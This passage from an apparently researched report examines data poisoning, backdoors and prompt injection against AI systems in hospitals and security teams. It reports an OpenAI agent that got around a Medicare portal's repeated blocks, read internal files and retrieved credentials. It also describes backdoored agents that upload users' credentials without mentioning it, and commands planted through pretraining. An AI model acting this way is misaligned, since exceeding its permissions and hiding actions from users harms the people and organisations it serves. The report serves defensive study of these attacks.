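| Fine-tuning sets | Contractors and data suppliers | False beliefs and backdoors |
| Shared model files | The publisher, or anyone who repackages the file | Backdoors |
| Analysts' past decisions | An intruder whose activity analysts have dismissed | A false belief that one kind of activity is harmless |

### False medical beliefs

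Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a pre-training experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. The team chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to TechSpot. In copies of the Pile, a widely used training dataset, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of these fields with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered copies made more false statements about that field and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

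The team then looked for the smallest amount that still had an effect. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that harmful content increased by 4.8% when vaccine misinformation made up one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. The attack required 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at this level of poisoning contained false information, but a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is the better measure of the attack's effect.

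A real attacker would have to get the fake articles into the dataset. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, the researchers showed that invisible code on a web page could hide a fake article from human visitors while leaving it available to software that collects training text. But they poisoned the models in a simulation, by editing the dataset directly, so the study didn't measure how many planted articles a developer's filters would remove.

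Fine-tuning can do more damage with far fewer examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used notes from 1,000 hospital patients. For each patient, they generated a normal and a harmful answer to questions about vaccination, medication and tests. They fine-tuned models on either the normal or the harmful answers, then tested them on 200 other patients. The table shows how often the models made each recommendation.

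| Model and training answers | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, clean | 99.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o, poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, clean | 100% | 5.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B, clean | 88.6% | 1.5% | 23.9% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B, poisoned | 2.5% | 74.1% | 84.6% |

Training on the harmful drug answers barely changed medical exam scores. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on MedQA, compared with 80.8% after training on the normal answers.

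However, the attack needed a high proportion of poisoned data. Mixing in clean answers weakened it, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the answers were harmful. It could therefore be carried out by a supplier who controls the whole fine-tuning set, rather than by an employee who can alter only a few records.

An attacker who controls the model file may not need to poison the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false biomedical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's weights, with little effect on its performance on other biomedical tasks.

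### Why a fixed number of documents can be enough

Alber's team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Both the number of articles and the amount of training text are 20 times larger than in the original attack, so the estimate assumes that an attacker must poison the same share of the data regardless of its size.

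*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

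| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to be 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

Because an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets don't protect larger models. The attacker's work stays the same, while the developer has more text to check.

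Suppose a simple classifier turns a score into a probability of disease, and one of its weights applies only to scans that contain a small marker. Clean scans have no marker, so training on them never changes that weight. The attacker adds scans that show disease, contain the marker and are labeled "healthy". Training on each one lowers the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the other weights fixed, about 110 such scans lower the score of a diseased scan with the marker from +2 to −2, and its predicted probability of disease from 88% to 12%. The attacker needs the same number of scans whether the training set also has 10,000 clean scans or a million.

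No marker separates a false belief about vaccines from what the model learns from genuine text on the subject. That text changes many of the same weights in the opposite direction, so more of it should weaken the attack. This may be why Yang and colleagues needed such a large share of harmful answers. Their experiment can't show whether the share or the number of harmful answers matters, because the two rise together in a training set of 1,000 patients.

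Real networks don't keep a separate weight for each trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents could plant something more useful to an attacker, such as a wrong dose or a command.

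### Backdoors that issue commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

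One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training.

When the trigger was the file path, the largest model issued the command for 92.7% of requests and the smallest for 13.1%. When it was the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 2.1%. A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on a single attempt is lower. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data.

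Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, worked much better than sample conversations that acted it out. For the largest model and the file path, the rate was 92.7% with prose documents and 3.2% with sample conversations. This makes filtering harder, because a poisoned technical note looks like millions of genuine ones.

The attack took about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Those documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly used to plant gibberish, so the command was much harder to plant. But Hu and colleagues tested 2,500 documents only with the rare string, and the file path might have worked better.

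Planting half a million documents would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one common training dataset.

### Compromised model files

An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training. Hospitals and security teams can download published models and run them on their own machines. This keeps sensitive data inside the organisation, but they have to trust whoever made the model.

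*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small open models on clean conversations about software tasks and poisoned copies. In the poisoned copies, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The models made this call for at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it. On requests with earlier dates, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model chose the right tool call 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations.

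Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With fewer clean examples, the model often uploaded credentials on ordinary requests too, which would make the backdoor easier to catch.

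An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed in three tests on an 8-billion-parameter model and changed only which ones it used. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%, so developers can't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit.

### Hospital data and shared suppliers

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, applies this research to hospitals. It combines results from 41 published studies with eight hypothetical scenarios. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi emphasises that the paper does not claim such attacks are happening now.

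| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Attacks with 100 to 500 poisoned examples succeed at least 60% of the time | Measured in laboratories, mostly on non-medical data |
| One dishonest member can poison a jointly trained model | Measured in simulations |
| Hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice | The team's own estimate |
| One compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions | Scenario |
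| Fake patients could poison records through ordinary visits | Scenario, which the team rates as low confidence |

The team is most concerned about insiders. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add data as part of their jobs, so they could add poisoned examples without touching the model or its code. In one scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of one million, which makes a classifier miss pneumonia in one group of patients. Doctors might attribute the errors to known inequalities in care. The team applies the fixed-number finding to scans, although Souly and colleagues tested only language models.

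Federated learning makes a poisoned record harder to find. In this method, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. If 50 hospitals count equally, one hospital's change has a fiftieth of its original effect, but a dishonest hospital can multiply its change by 50 to cancel this out. The server can reject changes that look extreme, but Abtahi and colleagues warn that an attacker can keep each change within the normal range.

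No one in such a project sees all the data. If 50 hospitals each have 20,000 records, 250 poisoned ones make up about 1.25% of one hospital's data but only 0.025% of the total. The poisoned records are therefore easiest to notice at the hospital that holds them, but that hospital may have added them itself.

A poisoned model from a supplier would spread further because many hospitals would build on it and each would see only a few of the failures. A hospital that trains its model in-house still faces this risk if it starts from someone else's model.

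In the most elaborate scenario, 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI scribes record what they say in notes that the health system later uses to train other models. The team estimates the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. But hundreds of people would have to keep the plan secret, and clinicians' exams and tests could contradict the script.

The team expects hospitals to notice a biased scheduling agent within three to six months, but thinks poisoned organ-transplant data could go unnoticed for three to five years because outcomes take so long to appear. These estimates are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how long a hospital would take to find a real attack.

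### Security tools trained on past decisions

Security tools can learn from analysts' past verdicts, and an intruder can influence those verdicts without access to the training system. Suppose a tool has seen 100 alerts about a remote-access program, 20 of them from real attacks. It estimates a 20% chance that the next one is an attack. An intruder with a stolen account then uses the program 300 times without doing harm, and analysts close all 300 alerts as harmless. The estimate falls to 20 in 400, or 5%. If the tool closes any alert below 10%, it will now close the one triggered when the intruder uses the program in a real attack.

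A triage model misled by a false explanation creates the same problem more directly. It closes an alert about a real attack, and the tool later trains on that alert as an example of harmless activity. If nobody reviews the closed alert, the wrong label stays in the training data.

Attackers could poison training data to make a classifier mistake malware for harmless files. In Canale's tests, MalConv accidentally learned to treat traces of certain toolchains as signs that a file was harmless. An attacker could try to create such a link deliberately by submitting many harmless files with an unusual feature to a collection that developers use for training, then building malware with the same feature. Every label would be correct, so rechecking the labels would not reveal the attack.

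The experiments by Souly, Hu and Pallakonda all used language models, so their figures for how much poisoned data an attack needs do not carry over to malware classifiers or alert-ranking tools.

### Checking data and models

Developers can start by recording the provenance of each training example, meaning where it came from and who changed it. If a source turns out to be malicious, they can remove everything it supplied and retrain the model. But provenance does not show whether an example is true, and examples poisoned by an insider come from a trusted source. Filtering can also fail when a few hundred poisoned examples are enough to compromise a model, because a filter that removes 90% of an attacker's 5,000 documents still leaves 500.

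Testing a model on data held out of its training is best at detecting a general loss of accuracy. It did not expose Alber's poisoned models, which matched clean ones on five medical benchmarks. If the held-out data come from the same poisoned source, the test may even count the model's repeated error as correct.

Alber's team had more success comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established links between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, but that figure does not measure how often the check rejects true statements. The check would not detect a hidden command, and its database needs regular updates because, as TechSpot notes, even the medical literature contains outdated treatments.

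Other checks examine the model itself. Pallakonda and colleagues found that, by their main measure, the weights of poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original model's weights as those of cleanly trained models had. Yang and colleagues found larger weights in poisoned models than in clean ones. Both comparisons need a clean model trained in the same way, which a hospital that downloads a finished model does not have.

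Anyone with the model file can instead test for the backdoor by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. At a high temperature, the SilentCall models uploaded credentials on 2% to 4% of requests even without the trigger, while the clean models never did. However, the researchers knew which command to look for. A simpler method is to check each tool call before it runs. The researchers' monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, but they tested it on only one malicious command.

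Rewording a question can also make a poisoning attack less likely to succeed. It cut the success rate of Yang's fine-tuning attacks on GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average, but by only about 10 points when the attacker had included reworded questions in the training data.

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models side by side and investigating when they start to disagree about one group of patients. They have not tested this, and models trained on the same poisoned file might make the same mistake.

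Privacy rules can slow an investigation once a hospital suspects poisoning. Finding coordinated false records means comparing many patients' charts, and many institutions avoid such searches because they fear breaking HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Abtahi and colleagues read both laws as allowing some analysis for security, with a documented purpose and safeguards, so they describe the obstacles as practical. Removing names from training data adds another obstacle, because investigators may be unable to match a suspect example to the original chart. A hospital can prepare by keeping a list, which only authorised investigators can open, that links each training example to its source.

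## Why integration makes the same weakness more costly

If a model treats a forged note as genuine, the mistake does little harm as long as nobody acts on the model's answer. The same mistake does more harm when the model can change records, serves many hospitals or triggers an action before anyone has checked the answer.

### What the model is allowed to do

An agent's permissions limit how much damage an attack can do. The agents in Shah's tests could run planted commands only because they had permission to run any command.

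Hospitals are now granting such permissions. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials. It found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, while 72% of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal sign-off from IT. A security team can't limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company that benefits if hospitals worry about these risks.

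An AI tool with too much access can leak data even without an attacker. In 2024, an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

### One supplier, many sites

Ordinary breaches have already harmed many hospitals at once because the hospitals depended on one company. In 2024, a ransomware group used stolen credentials to enter Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills, through a remote access portal that reportedly lacked a second login check. The attack disrupted billing and payments across the United States for weeks, as Amanna and Shinde recount. A year earlier, criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to take an estimated 60 million records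 from hundreds of organisations without having to enter the hospitals' core networks.

AI in health records is similarly concentrated, since most of Epic's customers use its AI. But hospitals that share a model don't necessarily share the text it reads, so a forged referral letter affects only the hospital that receives it. The damage spreads to other hospitals when the attacker's material is in something the supplier distributes, such as a guideline library, a tool description or the model's weights.

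An attacker can reuse work across systems that share a model. The attacks that Chen, Liu and colleagues developed against one agent often worked unchanged on other setups. Hospital systems running the same model with the same instructions would probably be more alike than those setups were.

### Speed

An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can make only a few mistakes an hour, but software that acts on a model's verdicts can wrongly disable hundreds of accounts in the same hour.

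Security tools have spread mistakes quickly without any AI or attacker involved. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which staff had to repair by hand.

Delaying every action can also do harm. If an intruder is using a stolen account, disabling it within seconds may prevent a theft that would otherwise be over before an analyst finished reading the alert. Automatic action therefore makes most sense where the tool is usually right and staff can easily reverse its mistakes. Staff can easily re-enable an account, for example, but they can't take back a drug that a nurse has already given.

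### Staff who accept wrong advice

Human review is supposed to catch the model's errors, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

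| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

Showing the model's reasoning may not solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding images that highlighted what the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, even though some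 of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

Neither study involved an attacker, and the participants knew that no patient depended on their answers. Real clinicians may be more careful, but they also have less time. An attacker could make the problem worse by choosing a plausible error. Crowley has a similar worry about security analysts, although the SANS survey does not measure how often they accept a wrong verdict.

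### Errors that leave a normal-looking record

A discharge summary that omits an allergy looks like any other summary, so it is harder to notice than a ransomware attack, in which screens lock and criminals ask for money. The physicians in the study by Hauke and colleagues rarely spotted similar omissions.

Evidence of the attack can also be lost. A hospital's log may show which doctor signed an order, but not the letter the model read before suggesting it. Unless someone kept the model's full input, an investigator would see what looks like an ordinary mistake by the doctor. The error can also do more harm each day as other staff read the patient's record and copy from it.

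### A worked example

Suppose an attacker gets a false guideline into a reference library that 40 hospitals share. The expected number of wrong answers that staff fail to catch is:

E = H × Q × r × s × (1 − c) × D

The starting values are assumptions:

- H = 40 hospitals.
- Q = 200 questions to the assistant per hospital per day.
- r = 1%, the share of questions for which the software retrieves the false guideline.
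- s = 30%, the share of those in which the model adopts the false advice.
- c = 50%, the share of wrong answers that staff catch.
- D = 30 days until someone removes the document.

The hospitals ask 8,000 questions a day. The software retrieves the guideline for 80 of them, and the model gives the false advice in 24 of those answers. Staff catch half of these, so they miss 12 a day, or 360 in 30 days. Not all of the missed answers would injure a patient.

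The next table changes one factor at a time. The range for attack success is close to what Sakib and colleagues measured with and without their defence. The share caught ranges from the rate for the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram study to a rate for very careful review. The upper values for hospitals and days come from the scenarios and estimates of Abtahi and colleagues, and the rest are guesses.

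| Factor | Lower-risk value | Errors missed | Higher-risk value | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Days until removal | 1 | 12 | 180 | 2,160 |
| Share retrieving the document | 0.1% | 36 | 5% | 1,800 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 60 | 60% | 720 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 72 | 20% | 576 |
| Questions per hospital per day | 100 | 180 | 400 | 720 |

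The number of hospitals changes the result most, by a factor of 200, followed by the time until removal, at 180. The attack success rate, which most laboratory studies focus on, changes it by a factor of 12. Doubling any variable except c doubles the total, so this ranking depends entirely on how widely each one might vary.

The table also treats the removal date as fixed, when it probably depends on the staff. Suppose that one in every 100 errors they catch leads someone to trace the false guideline, and that the supplier then deletes it everywhere. The expected number of missed errors before that happens is:

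(1 − c) / (c × 0.01)

With c at 50%, this formula gives 100 missed errors. The total no longer depends on the number of hospitals, because more hospitals make more errors each day but also find the cause sooner, after about eight days with 40 hospitals and 11 months with one. The share of errors caught now matters much more. If staff catch 90% of errors, they miss about 11 before someone finds the document, and if they catch 20%, they miss 400.

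This works only if one hospital's discovery protects the others. If each of the 40 hospitals had to trace the problem and delete its own copy, the expected total would be 4,000.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had used one of the company's own AI tools on the way. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's first incident report:

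1. In June, an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the intruders had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
2. In September, the intruders staged a fake recruitment process for another employee. The employee downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware.
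3. On 20 October, they used this employee's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One device had permission to deploy containers in Binance's systems.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that began the theft.

In the last step, the thieves moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*.

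The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI had blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* quotes the bureau's statement. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

It is less clear how the intruders used the AI tool. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in it, while Binance's statement refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". The intruders may have manipulated a model with injected text, or they may have used a tool that the employee's computer could already reach, so the theft is not a confirmed case of prompt injection. It does show how permissions can increase the damage from an attack, because access to one laptop and one internal tool let the intruders into two more engineers'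 machines.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026 that only the tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The published sequence of events supports that view. Fake interviews, malware and stolen credentials are old methods, and Binance might still have lost the money without the tool if the intruders had found another route between the laptops.

### The Medicare incident

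Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme (*Press conference*, 2026). Early accounts called it a hack, a word that suggests someone had sent the agent to break in.

OpenAI said nobody had. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and explained that its own models had done this during internal training and evaluation. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions.

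Albanese said that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent found a way around. Without an account or password, the agent sent instructions through the public reporting page and made the server carry them out. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email that the agent had read internal files and written a small test file. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but later said publicly that the agent had retrieved some.

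OpenAI and the government said they had found no sign that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

Like the Ontario meeting agent, this unauthorised intrusion was a case of software exceeding what its operators intended. It had no known human attacker. Nobody is known to have injected text or tampered with the model's training, so it was not an attack on a model, and counting it as a prompt injection would be a mistake. The agent was also not part of a health record system.

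The incident is more informative about detection. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

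Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### How often such attacks happen

Sceptics can point out that the largest known breaches did not require deceiving a model. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several. MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, lost the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people in 2024, and the insurer Medibank lost data on 9.7 million in 2022. Binance reported detecting and stopping 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used fake interviews and malicious developer tools.

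Criminals have good reasons to prefer these methods. A stolen password lets them search for what they want, while a forged referral letter works only if the software retrieves it, the model treats it as genuine and no clinician notices the forgery. Extortionists also need the victim to know about the attack, so a hidden error in a chart is of little use to them.

Few public reports, if any, link patient harm to an attack on a model. EchoLeak, GhostJacking and the false opioid dose in Doctronic's notes all came from researchers testing products, and no patient was hurt.

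Such attacks may happen without anyone recording them. To connect a patient's injury to injected text, someone would have to recognise that the advice was wrong, suspect something other than an ordinary mistake, and still have the text the model read. The Medicare agent ran commands on a government server, which ought to be easier to notice than a wrong sentence in a note, and the agency still missed it. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and is searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Few hospitals could afford such a search, even if they had saved what their models read.

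This reply explains why the count would be low if attacks were common, but it is not evidence that they are. The count would also be low if attackers were still succeeding with stolen passwords. For now, ordinary intrusion is the larger known danger, and nobody knows how often attackers deceive models in working hospitals or security teams. Past incidents are also a weak guide to the next few years, because until recently few hospitals had agents that could do much for an attacker.

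### What the tools are worth

An organisation that avoids AI because of these risks still has the problems that led it to consider AI. Few companies have enough analysts to read every alert, so intruders can already go unnoticed when nobody opens the alerts they trigger.

Canale's full pipeline removed 12 false positives a day in simulation, which would save analysts two hours at ten minutes an alert. On later runs, the model also hid a few attacks, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

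The measured gains from note-writing software are modest so far. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two products in a trial with 238 physicians. One reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Bettelheim points out that rural hospitals with tight budgets and overworked staff may need such software most and be least able to secure it.

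Human review reduces the time saved by a triage model more than the time saved by a scribe. A scribe can still save time if a doctor reads each note and signs each order, as long as reading is quicker than writing. A triage model saves time by closing alerts that no analyst will read. Having an analyst check every closed alert would remove most of that saving, so a security team that wants it has to accept that some of the model's mistakes will go unseen.

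## Defences that limit what a deceived model can do

A hospital or security team that lets a model act has to expect some attacks to deceive the model. Developers can train the model to resist injected instructions, and filters can screen its input. Software can separate trusted text from untrusted text, restrict what the model can do, or hold an action until a person approves it. Each defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break.

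### How often current models give in

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, that an agent would read during an ordinary task. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

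The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so an outsider writing to a clinic would probably succeed less often. However, attacks that work on a resistant model often work on others too. When the team reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, those attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

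If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. But attempts are rarely independent. All of Opus 4.5's failures came from 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Suppose a model always resists in nine situations out of ten and fails 5% of the time in the tenth. Its average failure rate is still 0.5%, but over 100 attempts an attacker in a randomly chosen situation has only about a 10% chance of success, while one who can find the weak situation has a 99% chance.

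Developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts, so readers can check the assumption. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
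|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

In all three cases, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if each attempt were independent. The setting also mattered a great deal. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%.

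On the Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, ten times as often as Opus 5. A single figure for prompt injection can mislead, however. In OpenAI's own tests from August 2026, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but a model that failed in 2.3% of scenarios would have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. Google and OpenAI also reported better resistance when they announced Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite these announcements in *SecPO* but do not think the problem is solved.

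### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Meta-SecAlign, a training method from 2025, puts untrusted text in a separate type of message so that the model can distinguish a doctor's request from a referral letter. Each training example pairs a request with a document that contains a planted instruction for some other task. The model learns to prefer answering the request over answering the planted instruction. In the original tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

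Those tests used a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead used software that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the text. It succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The team broke most of the 12 defences it tested more than 90% of the time, although researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team also invited more than 500 people to attempt attacks. On a subset of the tests, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

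Chen, Peng and colleagues changed Meta-SecAlign in two ways. They trained on stronger attacks, using another model to try 240 versions of each injection and keeping the best. They also changed the training objective. Let s measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer when its input contains an injection. It is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the attacker's answer. Let s₀ be the same measure for the original, untrained model. The loss on each example is:

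L = −log σ(β(s − s₀)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Once s is well above s₀, the loss is close to zero and further training hardly changes the model. Meta-SecAlign calculates s₀ with the injection present. The original model tends to follow injections, so s₀ is low and easy to exceed. SecPO calculates s₀ with the injection removed. The original model is then unlikely to give the attacker's answer, so s₀ is higher.

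As a hypothetical example, suppose s₀ is −50 with the injection and +100 without it, s has reached 20, and β is 0.1. Meta-SecAlign's loss is then about 0.001, so training has almost stopped. SecPO's loss is about 8, so training keeps strengthening the model's preference for the right answer.

The team applied both methods to the open model Qwen3.6-27B and attacked each version with their own variant of Nasr's search, allowing up to 800 attempts on each of 80 tests. The attacker succeeded in 78.8% of tests with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The success rate was 11.3% for GPT-5.5 and 90.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still cheap for someone who wants access to a hospital's systems.

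This kind of training depends on the surrounding software labelling untrusted text correctly. It targets instructions and offers less protection against false statements, because the model still has to use the medical facts in a referral letter. Many of the attacks that still worked presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. In more than half of the successful attacks on the DTap benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

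### Screening the input

Filters rely on attacks looking different from ordinary text. The commercial guardrails that Shah tested missed nearly all the commands planted in logs. Nasr and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, whose search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. One successful attack read like a routine company rule about deleting a temporary file.

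The search used each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a hospital normally could not see. But an attacker can install a publicly available detector and test attacks on it in private. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

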